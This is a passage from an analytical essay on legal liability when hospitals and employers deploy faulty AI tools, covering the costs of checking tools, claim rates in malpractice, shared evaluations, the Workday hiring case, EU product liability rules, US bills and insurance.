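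The hospital's own calculation is different, because it pays only for the harm that leads to successful claims. Suppose that is 3% of the harm. The standard check then saves the hospital 3% of $280,000, or $8,400, so a hospital that cares only about money will skip it. The check pays for itself only if

r > c ÷ (p × d × H)

where r is the share of the harm that becomes paid claims, c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the tool is bad, d is the share of bad tools the check catches and H is the harm a bad tool does. Here the claim rate would have to exceed $150,000 ÷ $280,000, or about 54%.

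Hospitals have other reasons to check. If a bad tool would waste $500,000 of the hospital's own money, the check saves another $35,000 on average, and the claim rate needed to justify it falls to 41%. Many managers also care about their patients whether or not anyone sues. But a hospital under financial pressure may question any expense that brings in no money.

Studies of medical malpractice have found that few injured patients file claims, and Shavell shows why the number of lawsuits may be too low. Suppose an accident that costs the victim $100 is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the risk to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues and the injurer takes no care. If victims did sue, the injurer would spend the $1, and the average total cost of care, injuries and lawsuits would fall from $100 to $4. But no victim has a reason to lose money on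 a lawsuit to protect other people. This is a particular problem with AI systems that do a little harm to each of many people, such as a screening tool that denies thousands of applicants an interview.

Courts could instead increase the damages. If injurers pay for only a share q of the harm they cause, dividing the damages by q makes their average payment equal to the harm. With a claim rate of 3%, a patient with a $1 million injury would receive about $33 million. One such award could bankrupt a small hospital. Awards larger than the harm can also make organisations too cautious, because courts sometimes find careful people negligent by mistake.

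### Sharing one evaluation

Making checks cheaper may be easier. If 200 hospitals want the same tool and share one $150,000 evaluation, each pays $750. The table shows the claim rate above which checking saves a hospital money, assuming each arrangement catches 70% of bad tools.

| Arrangement | Cost to each hospital | Claim rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital does its own evaluation | $150,000 | 54% |
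| 200 hospitals share one evaluation | $750 | 0.3% |
| Shared evaluation and a $30,000 local test | $30,750 | 11% |

If the claim rate doubled from 3% to 6%, a $150,000 check would save a hospital only $16,800, so the hospital would still not do it. Sharing the check between hospitals would make it worthwhile without any change in the law. In this example, shared testing does much more for patients than harsher liability would.

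Each hospital would prefer others to pay for testing the tool. With a claim rate of 3%, 18 hospitals could split the cost, pay about $8,333 each and save $8,400 each. But if they published the results, the other 182 would get them for free. Each hospital might therefore wait for others to act, and nobody would test the tool.

A hospital association could overcome this by paying for evaluations out of its membership fees. Or vendors could pay an independent laboratory and add $750 to each customer's price, though the laboratory might then go easy on vendors to keep their business. Selling the results only to hospitals that contributed would also discourage waiting, but it would leave patients at other hospitals exposed to a known fault.

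Under the rule in *Johnson*, a hospital also takes a risk by ignoring an existing evaluation. A jury might excuse a hospital for not spending $150,000, but it would probably be less forgiving if the hospital had not spent $750 on a report describing the fault that injured the patient.

The 11% figure for the local test is too optimistic because it includes faults the shared evaluation would find anyway. Suppose the shared evaluation catches 50% of bad tools and the local test catches another 20%, which work badly only for this hospital's patients. The local test prevents $80,000 of expected harm for $30,000, so it is still worth doing. But at a 3% claim rate it saves the hospital only $2,400, and the hospital would break even only at a claim rate of 37.5%. Shared testing therefore cannot replace liability or regulation for faults that depend on the local patients.

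### How buyers' demands reach the vendor

A vendor will spend more on safety if buyers will pay more for a safer product. Suppose one triage tool costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of being bad. A rival costs $600,000 because its vendor tests it more thoroughly, and it has a 2% chance of being bad. Either tool does $4 million of harm if it is bad.

| | Cheaper tool | Safer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500,000 | $600,000 |
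| Price plus all expected harm | $900,000 | $680,000 |
| Price plus 3% of expected harm | $512,000 | $602,400 |

A hospital that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safer tool. With a claim rate of 3%, it would buy the cheaper one. It would choose the safer tool only if the claim rate exceeded about 31%.

The hospital must also be able to tell which tool is safer. Shavell points out that if customers know only the average risk of all the products on sale, a seller that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it. No seller then has a reason to be careful unless it is liable itself. Published test results help buyers compare products.

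Buyers could influence vendors more directly through contracts. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to reserve the right to inspect the companies they deal with, and to pressure or punish those that break the law. A hospital worried about its own liability might demand similar rights from a vendor even if no rule required it. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system could give private enforcers too much unaccountable power. A dominant hospital chain could, for instance, use safety demands to extract discounts or exclude a small competitor's product.

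An indemnity can make even a low claim rate matter to the vendor. If 200 hospitals buy the cheaper tool, the expected harm across all of them is $80 million, and a 3% claim rate brings $2.4 million in claims. If every hospital has a full indemnity, the vendor pays all of it. The $150,000 evaluation that no hospital would do alone then saves the vendor $1.68 million, if the vendor fixes or withdraws the tools that fail.

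A hospital with a full indemnity has no financial reason to run its own local test. It would be better for the vendor to cover faults in the product, and for the hospital to pay for harm from using it on unsuitable patients or ignoring warnings. Shavell mentions a difficulty with small suppliers. If a hospital demands a lower price to cover its own legal risk, the supplier has less money left and therefore less to lose from an accident.

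Making the buyer liable does not have to protect the vendor. In *Taylor*, the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn the hospital, even though the hospital had its own duty to patients. But critics can reasonably object that the vendor of a faulty tool goes unpunished if the contract has no indemnity and product liability law does not cover the software. If a vendor could fix a fault once for all 200 hospitals, pressure on the vendor is likely to do more good than pressure on each buyer.

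### Paper compliance

A hospital that fears lawsuits might spend money on documents that impress a jury rather than tests that find faults. A policy, a committee and a completed questionnaire are much cheaper than a silent trial of the system. The risk is greater if the law rewards organisations merely for having them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe how parts of American law moved towards reducing the liability of companies that had compliance programmes or reported wrongdoing to the government.

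Courts can limit the problem by giving hospitals credit only for a test that could have led them to refuse the product.

Liability can also discourage hospitals from looking for problems. If a hospital tests its sepsis tool and finds that it misses two-thirds of cases, a patient's lawyer can use the result against the hospital. Arlen and Kraakman report that some states protected companies' environmental audits from disclosure. Similar protection for AI tests would make hospitals less afraid to run them but also deprive patients of evidence they need.

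Ward faced the same conflict over doctors. A week after *Pedroza*, Washington's highest court held that patients suing for malpractice could not obtain the records of hospital review committees. Ward feared that extending this rule to corporate negligence could make the new claim useless in practice. Ward proposed keeping the committees' records secret but letting a judge privately review the records of the doctor's former patients and give the plaintiff access to them. A similar compromise would suit AI, with the committee's discussions kept confidential and the tool's outputs and patients' outcomes available as evidence.

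Ward also mentions the objection that non-profit hospitals may not respond to liability because they do not seek profit. But a non-profit that pays $3 million in damages has $3 million less for nurses and equipment. The incentive to test AI tools is probably weaker where an insurer pays the damages and charges the same premium whether or not the hospital tests them.

### Useful tools that hospitals might refuse

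Buyers may also become too cautious. Shavell explains that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful people were, people may take more care than is worthwhile to avoid a mistaken verdict. A hospital's lawyers may think it safest to buy no AI at all, because patients who would have benefited from a tool will rarely know it, and few would sue.

Checks can also do harm by rejecting good tools. Suppose a good tool would bring patients $1 million of benefit, and the standard check wrongly rejects 5% of good tools. Since 90% of tools are good, this costs patients $45,000 on average. The check is still worthwhile, but its net benefit falls from $130,000 to $85,000. If fear of lawsuits led the hospital to reject 20% of good tools, patients would lose $180,000 on average, and the check would do more harm than good.

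With clear standards, buyers would know when they had done enough. Colorado's original AI Act created a presumption that a buyer had taken reasonable care if it followed the Act's steps. A court or legislature could do the same for a hospital that read the shared evaluation, tested the tool locally if it had enough patients, and monitored the results. The standard would have to be demanding, or it would encourage hospitals to comply only on paper.

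### Small buyers

The same check is worth less to a small clinic because fewer patients benefit. If a clinic has one-twentieth as many patients as the hospital, a bad tool would do $200,000 of harm there instead of $4 million. A $150,000 check would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the clinic should not do it. Even the $30,000 local test would cost more than it saved.

A sensible negligence rule would require the clinic only to read the $750 evaluation, avoid using the tool on patients unlike those in the evaluation, and watch for obvious errors. This would relieve the clinic of a burden it cannot bear, but its patients would be less safe than those of a large hospital. Clinics with similar patients could reduce the difference by sharing a second test. If 20 clinics split a $30,000 test, each would pay $1,500, although the test might miss a fault that affected only one of them.

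### Proving what a check would have found

An injured patient must also prove that a proper check would have exposed the fault, as in *Johnson*. Courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. If a standard check catches 70% of bad tools, the patient can argue that it would probably have caught this one. If it catches only 40%, the patient will probably lose, even though in the example that check would be worth doing, because it would prevent $160,000 of expected harm and cost $150,000.

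Shavell discusses an alternative called proportional liability, which makes a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If there was a 40% chance that a hospital's failure to run a check caused the harm, the hospital would pay 40% of the damages. The court would need a reliable estimate of that probability, and getting one might take an expensive trial.

An expert can still run the check the hospital skipped on an AI tool if someone has kept the old version and the relevant patient records, whereas nobody can now assess Dr Salinsky as he was in 1973. The contract should require the vendor to preserve each version for several years. If the hospital or vendor failed to preserve one, a court could presume that the check would have found the fault. The expert would need to settle on a reasonable test before seeing the patient's case, because it is easy to design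 a test that finds a known error.

### Negligence or strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, the hospital would pay for harm the tool caused even if the hospital had checked the tool carefully. Courts have been reluctant to impose it. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed jaw implant that a doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital could be negligent for not investigating the implant, but noted that a hospital's own small data set might mislead it.

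American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would exempt many AI tools from strict liability once most hospitals had them, even though a common tool can injure more people than a rare one.

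Changing to strict liability would not by itself make the $150,000 check more attractive. If every injury led to a successful claim, a hospital under strict liability would expect to pay $400,000 without the check and $120,000 with it. Under negligence, it would expect to pay nothing with the check and $280,000 without it, for the faults the check would have found. Either way, the check reduces expected payouts by $280,000.

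But strict liability has other advantages. Patients would not have to prove that the hospital was careless, so more of them would probably bring claims. Strict liability would also encourage care that a court cannot easily see, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror, which is Shavell's example. A hospital's equivalent might be how carefully the committee reads a test report before approving a tool.

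Strict liability also affects whether the hospital buys the tool. Suppose the tool brings an expected benefit of $200,000 after its price. The check costs $150,000 and leaves $120,000 of harm, a total cost to society of $270,000, so the hospital should not buy the tool. Under negligence, a hospital that does the check does not pay for the remaining harm, so it compares the $200,000 benefit with the $150,000 check and buys the tool. Under strict liability with full claims, it would bear the whole $270,000 and would not buy it.

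Splitting the damages between hospital and vendor can weaken strict liability. If each pays half regardless of fault, the check saves the hospital only $140,000, less than it costs, so the hospital would skip it even if every injured patient claimed. Shavell shows that negligence works better when several parties act independently, because a party that is careless when the others are careful pays for all the harm. The hospital and vendor could also solve the problem by agreeing to share the cost of the check.

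*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed strict liability with a limit for the banks, lawyers and accountants who help companies sell securities. They could not defend themselves by showing due diligence, but could agree in advance to pay only a stated percentage of the damages for fraud. If a hospital accepted 25% of the harm from its AI tools on these terms, its legal risk would be more predictable. But the standard check would then save it at most $70,000, so it would still need a cheaper shared evaluation.

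Applying strict liability to AI but not to the people it replaces can also discourage buyers from adopting safer tools. Suppose nurses working alone make 100 harmful triage errors a year, of which 20 are negligent, and a tool would reduce the total to 60. The hospital would be liable for 20 errors without the tool and all 60 with it, so it would have a financial reason to keep the more dangerous system. A negligence rule avoids this particular problem, because a hospital that had checked the tool properly would not have to pay for errors that reasonable care could not prevent.

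## Evidence from malpractice law, and other ways to assign liability

A hospital pays no damages to a patient who never sues. Two research teams measured how often patients make claims after negligent care. Doctors looked for injuries in random samples of hospital records, and the researchers then searched for malpractice claims by the same patients.

*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) studied New York hospital records from 1984. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 made a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5%. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) did the same with 14,700 records from 1992. Of 161 negligent injuries, 4 led to a claim, a rate of 2.5%. For injuries that caused significant or major disability,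 the rate was 3.8%.

| | Utah, 1992 | Colorado, 1992 | New York, 1984 | California, 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries per 100 hospital stays | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Negligent injuries for each claim | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Claims per 100 doctors per year | 7.1 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

Fewer than a fifth of negligently injured patients in Utah made claims. There was one claim for every five negligent injuries, but most claims did not involve negligent injuries. In the sample from Utah and Colorado, 18 patients made claims. The reviewers found negligence in only 4 of their cases and no injury from treatment in 10.

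These figures are old. With only four claims, the true rate in Utah and Colorado could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.9%. Even 4.9% is far below the 54% at which a hospital would recover the cost of the $150,000 check in the earlier example.

Old and poor patients were especially unlikely to sue. In Colorado, negligently injured patients who did not sue had seven times the odds of being 75 or older compared with patients who did, and 3.6 times the odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. If people injured by AI behave the same way, a hospital has the least financial reason to look for faults that affect these groups.

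A patient with a negligent injury is, however, on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without one, according to *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed, compared with 14 of the other 14,539, so the first group was about 26 times as likely to claim.

A single hospital would still struggle to learn much from its claims. At those rates, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year and 200 negligent injuries would expect about 5 claims from the injured patients and 19 from other patients. If it halved its negligent injuries, the total would fall from about 24 to 22. Claims vary by about five a year by chance, so its managers would probably not notice the drop.

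### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that looked at how the threat of malpractice suits relates to the quality of care. The studies used measures of the threat such as insurance premiums, past claims and changes in state law. Some studies appear more than once in the table because they measured several outcomes.

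| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. They could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies were too different. Counting studies instead gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large one.

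Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, found the conclusion convincing but pointed to weaknesses in the studies. Twenty-one of the 37 measured the threat of being sued by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. Bad care also produces claims, so an area with many lawsuits may have worse doctors to begin with, which could hide any improvement the lawsuits caused. Studies of changes in the law avoid much of this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, and a change they haven't heard of can hardly affect how they work.

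The effect on care may also depend on which part of the law changes. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used national hospital discharge records to study changes in the standard that courts apply to doctors. They found evidence that care may improve when the law demands a higher standard, but none that it gets worse after a state limits damages. In a 2014 version of the paper, they warned against drawing conclusions about liability in general from studies of such limits. For AI, this suggests that raising the standard from what most hospitals do to what a reasonable hospital would do might achieve more than increasing damages.

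A later study complicates the finding on damages. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2006 with hospitals in other states, and found that preventable harm to patients generally increased after the caps. The two studies used different periods and measures of quality, so neither refutes the other.

None of the liability measures listed by Mello and colleagues isolates a hospital's liability for careless credentialing, so the studies weaken the general case for deterrence without testing the claim in *Pedroza* that liability makes hospitals choose doctors better. Buying decisions might respond to liability more strongly than bedside care does, because a committee with a lawyer and several months can consider legal risk more carefully than a tired doctor on a night shift. But credentialing claims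 are harder to win than ordinary malpractice claims, since the patient must usually prove the doctor's negligence as well as the hospital's.

Researchers could test the effect of liability on buyers by comparing how often hospitals test AI tools locally in states that do and do not allow negligent credentialing claims. Local tests are much easier to count than the deaths they might have prevented. But the two groups of states may differ in other ways, so comparing hospitals before and after a court decision on such claims would be more persuasive.

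### The anaesthesia example

People who believe that liability improves care often cite anaesthesia. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, and many of the worst injuries happened because nobody noticed that a patient had stopped getting enough oxygen. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which shared an insurer, studied their claims and adopted monitoring standards in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the next year and began a project to study closed malpractice claims.

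*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, put anaesthetic deaths at about 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s and 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?*, disputed this and estimated about 1 in 13,000. They disagree partly over which deaths count as the anaesthetist's responsibility.

The cause of the improvement is also hard to establish. Eichhorn (1989) counted 10 serious accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals before the standards, and 1 among about 244,000 afterwards. Even if the risk had not changed, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

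New devices that measure blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide arrived in the same years, and a 1982 television documentary had alarmed the public. Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that death and brain damage had been falling as a share of anaesthesia claims since 1975, and that the decline did not seem to follow the spread of those devices.

Liability probably helped by giving the insurer a reason to pay for research and the profession a reason to act on it. The anaesthetists had a cheap, specific remedy that every hospital could use. A hospital told only that it may be sued over AI has no such remedy, which is another reason to share test results and records of AI errors.

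### Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change who is liable when clinical AI harms patients, and its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system's development and use is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

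In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and to hold organisations responsible for the tools they mandate.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in systems whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's position concerns regulation rather than who should pay damages, but if both groups got their way, vendors would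 be expected to do more monitoring while regulators could require less of it.

A good argument for the AMA's proposal is that a doctor cannot test triage software between patients and may not know that it used an outdated laboratory result. But "as intended" would need a careful definition, because a doctor who accepts an obviously absurd recommendation is using the product in the ordinary way and should probably still be liable.

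The link to required use also leaves a gap, because a hospital could call a tool optional while giving staff too little time to work without it. Even if the tool is truly optional, the hospital chose it, and under the reasoning in *Johnson* that choice creates the duty to check it. Protecting doctors from liability could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim in *Sampson* because its licence left medical decisions to the clinic, and a law that also protected the clinic's doctors would have made the widow's position worse.

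Sage and Underhill prefer enterprise liability, which makes the hospital rather than the individual doctor mainly responsible for malpractice on its premises. Mello and colleagues also support it. Hospitals and large groups now employ most American doctors, and many errors come from how an organisation works rather than from one person's inattention. Enterprise liability fits AI well because the hospital selects the tool, sets its alert threshold and trains the staff. It would not by itself make the vendor pay for a bad product.

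### Joining the hospital and the developer

Common enterprise liability would treat the companies behind an AI system as one defendant. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) proposed it for driverless cars, where an injured person may be unable to show whether the carmaker, the software company or a parts supplier was at fault. The idea comes from consumer protection law, which can treat closely connected companies as a single business.

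Suppose a triage system gives a heart attack patient a low priority rating, and she suffers $1 million of harm. The hospital blames the developer's model, and the developer blames the hospital's settings. Under ordinary negligence law, she might lose against both because she cannot prove which was at fault. Under common enterprise liability, she would have to prove only that the system's error injured her. She could collect the whole $1 million from either defendant, and the two would split the cost.

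If the developer could pay only $200,000, the hospital would owe the other $800,000. The hospital would therefore have a strong reason to examine its vendor's finances and insurance, and to ask who supplied the underlying model. It would also benefit from a contract, signed before anyone was hurt, that divided losses fairly.

Under this approach, a careful hospital would sometimes pay for a fault it could not have found. Splitting the damages equally would also weaken both parties' incentive to take care. A hospital that buys software on standard terms is not closely connected to the developer in the usual sense, because they have separate owners and may never have spoken. The approach seems fairest where the two design the system together or share control of it.

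### When a vendor acts as the employer

A job applicant has tried to hold the vendor directly liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. He sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

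Federal discrimination laws mainly cover employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. Mobley argued that employers had handed Workday a job they traditionally did themselves, deciding which applicants to reject. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet, which can sort applicants for an employer but has no role in the decision. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

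Under this theory, the agent is the company, not its software, which avoids the problem that a computer program cannot be a legal person. The theory also covers non-physical harm, which section 411 does not.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 could ask to join if the software had screened them out. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither order decided whether the tools discriminate. Mobley would still have to prove that they do, and Workday could argue that its criteria were reasonable.

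Employers would remain responsible for discrimination in their own hiring even if Mobley won. But a win would give vendors a reason to test for bias before selling, and to insist that customers test as well. Vendors could also ask customers to indemnify them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly defines software, including AI, as a product. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

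An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive makes both easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court may also presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects in later updates under its control and cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

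A hospital that only uses a tool is normally not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Suppose a hospital retrains a sepsis model on its own records. If the vendor supplied the retraining process and approved the result, the vendor would probably remain liable. If the hospital's engineers changed the model without the vendor's permission, the hospital could be strictly liable for the defects they introduced. The contract should therefore state which changes the vendor accepts as its own.

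The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a job applicant who was rejected unfairly cannot claim under it. National negligence law still governs a hospital that chose a tool carelessly. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, including against organisations that use AI, but withdrew it in 2025. European law therefore puts more pressure on the manufacturer than on the buyer. Fewer patients may also need to sue the hospital, because claiming against the manufacturer is easier.

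### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act is one of two Senate bills that would move liability in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Failing to test a system before buying it is neither of these, so state negligence law would remain the main source of a deployer's duty to test.

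Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update a model card and technical specifications. Reckless developers would get no protection. Buyers would receive better information, but a patient might have only the doctor and hospital left to sue, which is nearly the opposite of what the AMA wants. This would be a bad trade for patients if a hospital could not use the published documents to find the fault.

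Any bill that Congress has not passed before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. States have acted on narrower points. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

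### What insurers could do

Whoever is liable will usually want insurance. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide deck from NSO, which arranges malpractice cover for nurses, lists four factors that determine an AI tool's risk: how likely it is to cause an error, whether someone can catch the error, how much harm would follow, and how easily the injured person could obtain compensation.

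An insurer could turn these factors into a price. Suppose a triage tool rates 50,000 patients a year and makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 ratings. Nurses catch 80% of the 50 errors, and the remaining 10 do $200,000 of harm each. If the insurer ends up paying for 3% of that $2 million in harm, its expected payments are $60,000 a year. If busy nurses catch only 60% of the errors, expected payments double to $120,000. Basing the hospital's premium on these estimates would give it a reason to measure how often nurses catch mistakes.

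But the premium also falls if injured patients find it harder to sue, even though they are no safer. A discount also can't create much more incentive than the claims themselves. In the earlier example, the check that costs $150,000 reduces a hospital's expected payouts by $8,400, so an insurer could afford to offer a discount of roughly $8,400 at most.

An insurer that covers 200 hospitals using the same tool could save $1.68 million with one $150,000 evaluation, provided the hospitals stop using the tool if it fails. A vendor that indemnifies them all could do the same. The insurer could pay for the evaluation and require the hospitals to act on the results as a condition of cover. Harvard's shared insurer had a similar reason to support research into anaesthetic injuries.

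When many hospitals use the same AI tool, their insurer also risks having to pay claims from all of them at once, which insurers normally try to avoid. Suppose the 200 hospitals use different tools, each with a 10% chance of being bad and causing $120,000 in paid claims. The insurer expects about 20 bad tools and $2.4 million in claims, and its losses will usually be within about $1 million of that. If all 200 use the same tool, the average is still $2.4 million, but there is a 90% chance of no claims and a 10% chance of $24 million. The insurer must hold much more money in reserve for the same average loss, and it may prefer not to cover AI at all.

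Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional terms that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional services. Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018 and can insure a vendor's promise that its model will reach a stated level of performance. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's market that cover claims arising when an AI system performs badly.

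Many older malpractice policies do not mention AI, so a hospital and its insurer may disagree after an injury about whether the policy applies. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers that tool's errors, and whether it still does if the tool acts without a doctor's approval. An exclusion for generative AI might rule out cover for an assistant built on a language model but not for a conventional triage score that does the same job.

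NSO also advises buyers to use their bargaining power to obtain monitoring support, an indemnity, adequate insurance on the developer's part and the removal of disclaimers. A small clinic may get none of these, but it can still ask for the vendor's insurance certificate and check the limit. If a fault injures patients at 200 hospitals and a $5 million limit applies to all claims together, the policy provides an average of only $25,000 per hospital.
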